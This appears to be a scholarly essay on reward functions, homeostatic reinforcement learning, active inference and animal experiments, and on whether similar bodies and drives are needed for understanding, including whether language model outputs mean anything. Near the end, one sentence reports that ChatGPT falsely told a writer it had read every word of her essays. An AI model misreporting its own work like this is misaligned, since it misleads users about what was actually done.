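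They also checked how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies don't look much like the needs of animals, so we can't infer from this how often real tasks are inexpressible. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will live in before she can write his reward.

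### Comparing hunger with pain

Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of someone's goals for the reward hypothesis to hold, treating goals as preferences between outcomes. Abel and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that a Markov reward can capture these preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns timing.

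The axiom of completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some philosophers think that certain values can't be compared in this way. The hunger striker may have no common scale for her health and her cause, and if so, no reward function describes her goals correctly. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a second signal, a multiplier on later rewards, can express some preferences that a simple sum of rewards can't, but the result still assumes that the agent can rank its options.

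Bennett makes a similar assumption in his 2023 definition of an organism, because he represents preferences with natural numbers, and any two natural numbers can be compared. His definition of a task doesn't require this assumption.

### The signal and what surrounds it

Bennett's work also uses reward. He and Maruyama used hunger and pain "as objective functions", and in his 2023 account an organism learns its preferences by reinforcement, with its feelings determining the reward. He says that anyone who isn't concerned with conscious experience can simulate the feelings with reward functions. So an embodied organism and a reward-maximising agent can have the same kind of signal.

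The two accounts differ more in what the signal can depend on and in how a change of body affects the task. The bacterium's *k* has to be in its own vocabulary, whereas Alice can base Bob's reward on facts that Bob cannot detect. Bob still has to receive the reward, though, and once he does, it can play much the same role for him as *k* does for the bacterium. Alice can also give Bob new sensors without changing his goal, while for Bennett a new sensor changes the vocabulary and can therefore change the task.

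A faulty signal causes the same trouble for both accounts. If a mouse's hunger signal rewards it for going without food, and success means maximising that reward, the mouse succeeds by starving. An MDP can't show that this is a failure, just as Bennett's formula couldn't for the bacterium with *k* reversed. In both cases, someone has to decide whether *R*, or *D*, follows the signal or the need. A reinforcement learning theorist who thinks the mouse is failing could compute the reward from its bodily state, so that running out of energy reduces its reward even when its hunger signal is wrong.

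## Reward models built on bodily needs

A seed helps a starving mouse more than a mouse that has just eaten, but a fixed reward for eating gives the seed the same value in both cases. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead computes the reward from the state of the animal's body. It draws on the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce bodily drives.

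### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of regulated quantities, *H* = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), which are Ashby's essential variables under another name. Each quantity *h*ᵢ has a set point *s*ᵢ, its ideal value. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises with distance. An outcome *K*, such as a meal, changes the body from *H* to *H* + *K*, and its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

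*r*(*H*, *K*) = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose that energy is the only quantity, and that *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. Drive then equals the deficit squared, and one unit of food has these values:

| Energy deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last reward is negative because eating takes a sated mouse past its set point. For the same reason, a bigger meal isn't always better. At a deficit of 4, a meal of four units gives a reward of 16, but a meal of eight gives none, because it leaves the mouse as far above the set point as it was below. Earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, which would make the second meal twice as rewarding as the first. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two predictions against each other. Their formula treats excess and shortage alike,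 though, which is unrealistic for blood sugar, since a fall of 3 millimoles per litre from a normal level is an emergency but an equal rise usually isn't.

The formula also makes the mouse cautious. At a deficit of 4, two guaranteed units of food are worth 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth 8 on average.

Other needs go into the same sum. If the mouse also has a water deficit of 4, its drive is √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and one unit of food lowers it to about 18.4. The food is now worth about 4.3 instead of 7. Real animals show similar effects. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

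When needs conflict, the scale for comparing them depends on the theorist's choice of units. If the theorist measured water in smaller units, the same thirst would count for more. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of such models, includes an alternative in which separate sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to select the next action. Each sub-agent can then learn on its own scale, but selecting an action still requires comparing the sub-agents.

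### Reward and stability

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under certain conditions, an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Let *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The discounted sum of rewards is

*G* = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

which we can rearrange as

*G* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

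The starting drive *D*₀ is the same whatever the animal does, so if γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises *G* also minimises the discounted sum of later drives. The proof assumes that the animal ends at its set point and that its estimates of how outcomes affect its body are right on average.

For example, a mouse with a deficit of 2 might go straight to food, so that its deficit falls to 1 and then to 0. Or it might wander first, so that its deficit rises to 3 before falling to 2, 1 and 0. With γ at 0.9, the direct route earns 3.9 and the detour about 2.7. Without discounting, both earn 4, because the reward for falling from 3 to 2 cancels the punishment for rising from 2 to 3.

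Keramati and Gutkin think this explains why animals discount future rewards. The explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the mouse instead lost points at each step in proportion to its current drive, it would prefer the direct route even without discounting.

The condition that the animal's estimates are accurate matters more in practice. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals use taste and smell to estimate roughly what a meal will do. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, even though water in the stomach also helped satisfy their thirst. Saccharin has the opposite effect because it tastes as if it will provide energy but provides none. An animal that maximises its estimated reward can therefore fail to meet its bodily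 needs.

A learned response can also come before any deficit. In one experiment, rats were given a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A thermostat can't do this, because it responds only after the temperature changes. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm themselves at the cue because doing so reduced the temperature deviation that followed.

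The agents also learned to avoid extreme states without visiting them. One agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time in either direction. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. But each step away from the set point brought a small punishment, and an animal that finds a poisonous berry may not get such a gradual warning.

Keramati and Gutkin accept that the theory doesn't cover everything an animal finds rewarding. Company and novelty, for example, have no obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin also mention parental sacrifice, in which reproduction takes priority over stability, as it does for the brooding octopus.

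### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a new bodily need can change an animal's response to a cue before it has learned anything new about the cue. They trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube released a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed another lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever.

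After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that mimic the effects of salt deficiency. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any fluid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, but their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. A few days later, when their salt balance had recovered, the salt lever again became partly repulsive.

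Stored reward values don't predict this. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the animal keeps an estimate of each cue's value and corrects it a little after each outcome. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1, salt is now worth +1, and each correction removes a tenth of the error. When the lever appears, its value is still −1, because the rat hasn't tasted salt in its new state. Presenting the lever without salt could only move the value towards zero. With salt, the value would become positive only after seven tastings.

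*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) contrasts such stored values with model-based learning, in which an animal represents what leads to what and works out values when it needs them. Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts the salt result if the rat's learning is model-based. The rat remembers that the lever brings salt and computes what salt would do for its body now. By the squared-deficit formula, one unit of salt is worth −1 to a rat that has enough and 7 to a rat with a deficit of 4. If the rat instead stored a value for each combination of lever and bodily state, it would have no value for a state it had never been in.

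Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which bodily state adjusts a learned value when the cue appears. In the simplest case, the adjusted value is *r* + log κ, where *r* is the learned value and κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned it. If *r* is −1 and the logarithm is natural, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7. κ has to apply specifically to salt, because a general increase would also have made the third lever more attractive. The model in *Neural Networks With Motivation* is simpler and multiplies salt's value by −1 in the normal state and +1 in the deficient one.

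Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value for each kind of reward and weight it by their current need:

*V*(*x*) = *m*₁*V*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*V*₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the external situation, *V*₁ might be the value learned for food and *m*₁ the animal's present hunger. When a need changes, its weight changes immediately and the stored values can stay the same. Millidge and colleagues argue that such a simple mechanism is plausible because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. They also reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to cues for food and others more to cues for juice. This result agrees with the proposal but rests on very little data.

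All the successful models include a link between salt deficiency and the memory of a salty taste, which the rat can't have learned from experience of the deficiency. The link is probably innate, since wild rats often run short of salt. The experiment therefore supports the embodied view that the body helps determine what a situation calls for, though it doesn't show that rats could adapt as quickly to every new need.

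Rats don't always adapt so quickly even to salt deficiency. In earlier experiments, rats that had to perform an action to get salt often didn't perform it more when they became deficient until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think their rats changed immediately because the lever was a distinctive cue for salt. Stored values may still control some of a rat's actions while its present needs control its response to cues.

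### Rewards that evolve

A reward function can also come from a simulated version of evolution. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, which measures how well its life has gone from evolution's point of view. They look for the reward function that produces the fittest agents:

*r*⁺ = the *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*)

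Here *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from *r*, *F*(*h*) is its fitness, and the average is over the environments it might live in.

The reward function that most improves an agent's fitness can differ from the fitness measure itself. In one simulation, an agent in a small grid needed food and water. Its fitness counted only the time it spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but rewarding relief from thirst helped the agent learn more quickly how to stay fed. This is a plausible explanation of why animals have several drives instead of a single drive to reproduce.

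The designer no longer writes the reward but still chooses the fitness function, the environments, the learning method and the range of rewards to search. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes the explicit fitness score. Simulated agents inherit mutated copies of reward functions, and births and deaths determine which functions spread. When food was scarcer, or moved from time to time, agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. Too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. The designer still decided what could be rewarded and what led to birth or death.

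### Valuing interactions

The computer scientist Olivier Georgeon and his colleagues assign value to interactions rather than states, an approach they call interactional motivation. An example is the enactive agent in Hadfi's maze experiment, which values steps and turns but not food. The agent records which interactions tend to follow one another, and chooses what to try by multiplying the value of each possible interaction by its estimated probability.

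Suppose that every time the agent has bumped into something, its next attempt to step has also failed. Trying again then scores −1 and turning scores −0.3, so the agent turns, without needing to know where it is or that there is a wall. Over 15 runs, Hadfi's agents had fewer and fewer interactions with negative values, which suggests they had learned some of the regularities of the maze.

This resembles O'Regan and Noë's account of perception, because the agent learns how its input depends on its movements. But the mathematics is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than the name suggests. Whether a step succeeds depends on the state of the maze, which the agent can't observe, so an outside observer could describe the values as rewards for transitions between these hidden states.

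The designer fixes the list of basic interactions and their values. In Hadfi's version, a successful step has the same value however long the agent has gone without food. The body's movements determine what the agent can value, but its needs don't change those values. A designer could combine Georgeon's approach with Keramati and Gutkin's by making the values depend on an energy level.

### Expecting to be well

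In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, an organism acts to make its sensations match the ones it expects. A mouse's internal model assigns high probability to a normal body temperature and low probability to a dangerous one. When the mouse gets cold, it can reduce the mismatch by moving somewhere warmer. "Expect" has an unusual meaning here. A starving mouse in an empty cage has little reason to predict a meal, but its model still treats being fed as the probable condition for a mouse.

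Keramati and Gutkin show how close active inference is to their own theory. In active inference, the surprise of a bodily state *H* is −ln *p*(*H*), so less probable states are more surprising. If *p*(*H*) is proportional to *e*^(−*D*(*H*)), where *D*(*H*) is the drive, surprise equals drive plus a constant. When drive is the deficit squared, a deficit of 3 is about 1,100 times as probable as a deficit of 4. Eating one unit at a deficit of 4 then reduces surprise by 7, which is equal to the reward it earned before.

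Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agent, which has to compute a reward, an active inference agent needs only its model and its expectations. It also values information for its own sake, so it may explore a new tunnel to find out what is there.

A well-known objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. Friston and his colleagues reply that an animal with a body like ours doesn't expect to stay in the dark and starve, so it would find the room increasingly surprising. This is a good reply, but it depends on expectations that the agent must not revise. If a mouse could learn to expect hunger, it could stop being surprised by it without eating.

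The designer of an artificial agent therefore chooses its preferred bodily states as well as most of the model's structure. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) propose reducing this dependence on the designer by building programs that can't be separated from their hardware. What such a program had learned would be lost when the hardware failed, with no copy to restart. Ororbia and Friston consider intelligent behaviour inseparable from persisting in an environment that could destroy the system. This is closer to the enactive idea of self-maintenance than a list of preferred states is.

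### Recent agents with simulated needs

The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) have simulated bodies that can come to harm, and their reward is proportional to how much closer their internal state gets to a set point. The experiments compare letting an agent observe its partner's internal state with letting the partner's state directly affect the agent's own. In three simple environments, agents helped each other only when their partner's state affected their own. One would expect this of agents that act only to regulate themselves, because a partner's need enters their reward only through that coupling.

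*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a simpler signal to adjust how a navigating agent learns and decides:

*M* = ξ₁(1 − *b*) + ξ₂τ

Here *b* is the share of battery charge left, τ is time pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two ξs are weights. With both weights at 0.5 and time pressure at 0.4, *M* is 0.2 on a full battery and 0.6 when a fifth of the charge remains. A higher *M* increases the penalty for wasteful behaviour. The agent's internal state thus affects how it navigates, but its designers still chose navigation as the task. A low battery matters partly because it could stop the agent from completing that task.

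### Who sets the set points

Enactivists can object that all these designs move the designer's choice elsewhere without removing it. Rafiee and Sutton make this objection to control systems, which can measure whether they are getting closer to a target but don't supply the target. They think active inference and intrinsic rewards for learning or exploring only partly let an agent set its own standard. They also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest it could mean preserving its battery charge, hardware or learned skills.

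Like robots, animals don't choose their own set points. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the set points, along with the exponents *m* and *n*. A mouse inherits its normal body temperature, just as a simulated mouse gets one from its programmer.

Froese and Ziemke could answer here, as they could about needs, that what sustains a set point now matters more than where it came from. If a programmer changes a simulated mouse's temperature set point from 37°C to 50°C, the agent will pursue the new value just as successfully. A real mouse that warmed itself to 50°C would die because its proteins and membranes can't survive the heat. The programmer could also make the simulated mouse die at 45°C, but that limit would be the programmer's choice too.

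A real body may not store a set point. On the "settling point" theory, body weight stays roughly constant because opposing processes balance, as the level of a lake does when inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can still describe such a system with a drive function whose lowest point is the settling point. Their mathematics is therefore compatible with either view of the body, but we can't tell from a drive function that fits an animal's behaviour whether the animal has a target or what makes reaching it good for the animal.

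Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that rewards come from evolution but don't think evolution alone can explain agency. They turn to theories of the origin of life and to the physics of how systems sustain and copy themselves, since a system had to do both before selection could give it set points.

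## Why mutual understanding may depend on similar bodies and drives

If an organism's body and drives determine its task, two organisms with different bodies and drives can have different tasks in the same place. Bennett concludes that they will tend to misread each other. Each explains the other's behaviour in terms of goals it could have itself, and the other's real goal may not be one of them.

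Dog owners sometimes mistake their dog's reaction to scolding for guilt about stealing food. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz varied whether dogs ate a forbidden treat and whether their owners believed they had. The dogs' guilty look depended on whether their owners scolded them, not on whether they had eaten the treat.

### Inferring another's goal

In his 2023 paper, Bennett says that one organism affects another when it causes the other to make a different decision than it would have made otherwise. Suppose one mouse is about to eat some seeds when a second mouse shoves it away. If the first mouse can distinguish the second mouse's interference from other events, it can treat each instance of interference as an example of what the second mouse is trying to do.

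The first mouse then asks, in effect, what would make it act like that if they changed places. Let ζ be its experience of being shoved. The possible explanations are the tasks that share a model with ζ:

Γ = {ω : *M*(ζ) ∩ *M*(ω) ≠ ∅}

The mouse keeps the tasks in Γ that it would itself most prefer, according to the preference function in Bennett's definition of an organism. If several tasks tie, it chooses the weakest.

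Suppose three tasks would explain the shove, and the first mouse gives eating the seeds a preference of 8, sheltering in that corner 5 and picking a fight 2. It infers that the second mouse wanted the seeds. If the second mouse wanted shelter, weakness can't correct the error, because it only breaks ties, but more experience might. If the second mouse keeps defending the corner after the seeds have gone, eating no longer explains its behaviour, and sheltering becomes the best remaining explanation.

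Bennett's method works best when the two organisms have similar preferences. Members of the same species often do, but not always. A hungry octopus that used the method on a brooding female of its own species might conclude that she was guarding food rather than eggs.

Bennett's later work treats similarity partly as a way to save effort. In his thesis, he suggests that an organism should start by assuming that others share its preferences, then adjust. He notes that people tend to assume others believe as they do, and that this can help them learn about one another. Bennett and colleagues say that belonging to the same species makes prediction easier but doesn't remove the need for what they call a second-order self, an organism's prediction of how another organism predicts it. A predator might need one to work out how its prey, usually of another species, will respond to its approach.

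### From manipulation to shared signs

An organism that can predict another can also try to manipulate it. If both do this, each has to consider how its own intentions look to the other. Bennett compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player gains by cheating in any single round but both players can do better over many rounds by cooperating. If they can read each other's intentions accurately, pretending to cooperate won't work, so the best policy may be to cooperate sincerely. They need not cooperate on everything; two dogs may hunt together and still compete for a mate. Bennett argues that over many interactions a population comes to favour signs that have similar effects on all its members, and that these conventions can grow into language.

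This explanation requires organisms to read each other's intentions fairly well before they have any shared signs. Simpler creatures can develop signals without this ability. For example, flowers and bees evolved a signalling system even though flowers don't infer what bees want. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has also shown in simple models that players can settle on shared signals just by repeating whatever worked before.

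Bennett means a more demanding kind of communication, which the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1957. On Grice's account, a speaker means something if she intends her audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. A host who yawns because he is tired may lead his guests to think it's late without meaning that it is, but he does mean it if he yawns theatrically while looking at the clock.

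In Bennett's version, the speaker intends the listener to interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to her own. Bennett defines a symbol as a task that an organism can use to interpret a situation. Two symbols α and ω are roughly equivalent, written α ≈ ω, if the feelings, experiences and preferences associated with them are in some sense the same for both organisms. For feelings, this means *f*ₖ(α) ≈ *f*ₒ(ω), where *k* is the speaker and *o* the listener.

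Bennett thinks it must be possible to measure this similarity and set a threshold for it, but he provides neither. The feelings of *k* are statements in *k*'s vocabulary and those of *o* are statements in *o*'s, so comparing them would require some way to translate between two bodies. A threshold also means that understanding doesn't necessarily carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose two people can understand each other if their symbols differ by no more than 5 units. If Ben's symbol differs from Ann's by 4 units and from Cara's by 4, he can understand both women, but they may not understand each other.

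The 2023 paper gives five conditions for comprehending meaning:

- The organisms can affect one another.
- They have similar feelings.
- They have similar experiences, so that their symbols are roughly equivalent.
- They have similar preferences, which lead them to infer each other's intentions correctly.
- They are "reasonably performant", meaning that they decide about as rationally as natural selection requires.

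In the thesis, Bennett keeps only three conditions: the ability to affect one another, similar experiences and similar preferences. He adds that roughly equivalent symbols "result in similar behaviour". This makes the idea easier to test, because a biologist can observe whether two animals respond alike to an alarm call but can't directly compare their feelings. It also allows organisms with rather different feelings to understand each other.

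Other enactivists think of understanding as something people create together, rather than a match between two minds. Gefter describes a conversation in which one person speaks, the other suggests what he might mean, and he rephrases, until they reach a meaning that neither had at the start. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of someone who says she was melancholy and then describes a day on which she could barely function. Her listener, who had thought the word meant something milder, revises his understanding of it. Such repairs are common; in a study of transcribed English speech that Kennington cites, about 3.5% of turns involved a request for clarification. If people can correct misunderstandings as they talk, they may need to be only similar enough to notice them.

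### The mirror symbol hypothesis

Bennett and Maruyama suggested in 2021 that an agent could understand others by using the same symbols for its own actions and theirs. When it sees someone burn their hand, the symbol for this event brings back its own experience of being burned. The agent would have wanted its own pain to stop, so it infers that the other person wants the same. To empathise in this way, it must keep track of whose pain it is. Otherwise it would become distressed too, as babies sometimes do when they hear another baby cry.

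They called this the mirror symbol hypothesis, after mirror neurons. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues found cells in the motor areas of macaque brains that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw a person do so. In 2005 the same group reported that some cells responded differently to a grasp depending on whether the experimenter was about to eat the food or put it in a container. The group inferred that the cells help monkeys understand intentions. But the container was visible only when the experimenter was going to use it, so the monkeys could also have learned to associate the container with what came next.

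The evidence that people need mirror neurons to understand actions is weak. The psychologist Gregory Hickok has pointed out that some patients with brain damage can no longer produce speech properly but still understand it. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a few people born with absent or very short arms, who recognised and predicted arm and hand movements about as well as anyone else, although they could never have made those movements. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur argue that mirror neurons acquire their properties through learning, and that they help people tell observed movements apart rather than work out the intentions behind them.

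Bennett and Maruyama were specifying a machine, which could use shared symbols whether or not brains do. This criticism therefore doesn't refute their hypothesis, but mirror neurons give us little reason to think it describes people. The study of people without arms is also evidence against the idea that mutual understanding strictly requires similar bodies.

Bennett and Maruyama allowed an exception to their rule that agents need similar compulsions and experiences to understand each other. An agent without human-like drives could still learn something about what people feel by watching their reactions, as long as those reactions mattered to its own goals.

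### Different feelings, different species

People born unable to feel pain are a good test of whether understanding a feeling requires having had it. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared twelve of them with people who feel pain normally. The twelve tended to underestimate the pain in videos of injuries that showed nobody's reaction, but they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as the comparison group.

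So similar feelings seem to help most when there is no reaction to observe. This fits the exception that Bennett and Maruyama allowed better than it fits the 2023 list of conditions. A defender of the list could reply that these people still feel fear, nausea and grief, which are similar enough to pain. That may be right, but we can't tell how much similarity is enough without a way to measure it.

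Communication between species also suggests that a shared interest in one situation can be enough. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey hunters use a trill followed by a grunt to attract a bird called the greater honeyguide, which leads them to a bees' nest. The hunters take the honey and leave wax, which the bird eats, so both want the nest opened even though they want different things from it. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues found that this call raised the chance of being shown a nest to 54%, compared with 17% for other sounds.

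Needs can also determine which signals an animal responds to. In 2004 Hugo Rainey and his colleagues played recordings of monkeys' alarm calls to hornbills in Ivory Coast. Eagles hunt hornbills but leopards don't, and the hornbills responded to the calls that monkeys make when they see eagles but not to the ones for leopards.

These examples support the idea that drives influence which signs matter to an animal. They don't show Gricean communication, since a hornbill can benefit from a monkey's alarm call without recognising any intention behind it.

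### Signals that humans might not notice

In 2021 Bennett applied his idea to the Fermi paradox, the contrast between the apparently high probability of life elsewhere and the lack of evidence for it. He imagined a nonhuman intelligence that sends radio signals near Earth without trying to contact people or hide from them. If its compulsions were unlike ours, its signals might concern nothing that matters to us, and we might not notice that they were signals. He argued that people's attention already filters out much of what is irrelevant to their needs.

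He gave a separate reason based on compression. A sender who wants to save energy will remove every predictable pattern from a message, and the result looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder. This could happen even if the sender had exactly our drives.

In the 2023 paper, Bennett added that an organism's vocabulary may lack anything that corresponds to another's intentions. Humans missed the ultrasonic calls of bats for a similar reason until 1938, when Donald Griffin and George Pierce picked them up with an electronic detector. In that case, people lacked a sensor rather than an interest in bats, so an instrument solved the problem.

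People also notice patterns that have nothing to do with hunger or pain. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell noticed a faint, regular radio pulse in her data, and she and her colleagues half-jokingly considered whether aliens were sending it. The pulse came from a rapidly rotating star, the first known pulsar. Bennett could reply that curiosity is a human drive too, and that it draws people to patterns such as a regular pulse. His conjecture remains possible but hard to test, because we would expect to hear nothing whether aliens were incomprehensible or did not exist.

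### Do language models mean anything?

Bennett applied his conditions to language models in 2023. He argued that these models have no feelings to drive them, so they can't have symbols roughly equivalent to ours. People attribute motives to the models' words because we evolved to infer the intentions of creatures that do have feelings. He concluded that language models "do not mean anything at all" by what they say, though he accepted that their output could be useful.

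He also thought they learned needlessly complicated representations. As evidence, he cited their trouble with arithmetic and an answer from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, that treated one person with several hobbies and professions as several people. Unlike the argument from feelings, this one depends on how capable the models are. His observations were fair for the models of early 2023, but they are weak evidence about current ones, which can do much harder mathematics.

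Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on feelings. Their example, "A bat is stuck in the window", could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention settles which. They argue that intentions are needed even for unambiguous words, because the same sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages. A language model learns to predict fragments of text, so if it has any intentions, they concern the next fragment and not bats.

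Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in part that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the model's input. Later layers combine the word with its context, so the vectors for the two kinds of bat can differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that a vector that varies with the topic does not amount to an intention to refer to anything.

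Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words can get their reference from a community. Someone who has read only one false claim about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to refer to him, because other people have used it that way. Models learn from text in which words already have such a history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor.

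Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, distinguish what a sentence means from what its producer means. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message intended for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse carries out a medical test at four, she has followed the instruction, whatever the doctor had in mind. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can likewise be true when a chatbot produces it. They add that critics also rely on such meanings. ChatGPT told a writer that it had read every word of her essays when it hadn't, and that statement could be false only if it had a meaning.

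The doctor's case shows that meaning can differ from intention, but not that words can have meaning without any intention behind them, because the doctor did intend to write an English sentence to someone. The point about false statements is stronger, and it is compatible with much of what Bennett said, because Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions and leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything.

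Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who wanted either recognition for something or an evaluation of it. In six models, a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal states which of the two the sender wanted, but three of the models often didn't act on this information by default. For instance, a person might share a finished project to celebrate it and get a review of the code. The finding suggests that a system can pick up some human intentions without human drives, perhaps because its training text records so many human reactions. However, detecting this information with a classifier doesn't show that the model understands it.

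Researchers also disagree about whether understanding requires feelings. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) distinguish the structure of meaning from the conscious experience of it, and argue that genuine understanding requires only the structure. Kennington, whose view is closer to Bennett's, thinks language models can understand language abstractly but miss part of what words mean, because they have never been thirsty and then had a drink, or sat down after hours of walking.

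A person born unable to feel pain lacks the experience behind the word "pain" in much the same way, and few people would say that she means nothing when she warns a child that a burn will hurt. But she has many other feelings, and there is no good evidence that a language model has any. Her case shows that someone can talk meaningfully about a feeling she has never had, but not that a speaker with no feelings could.
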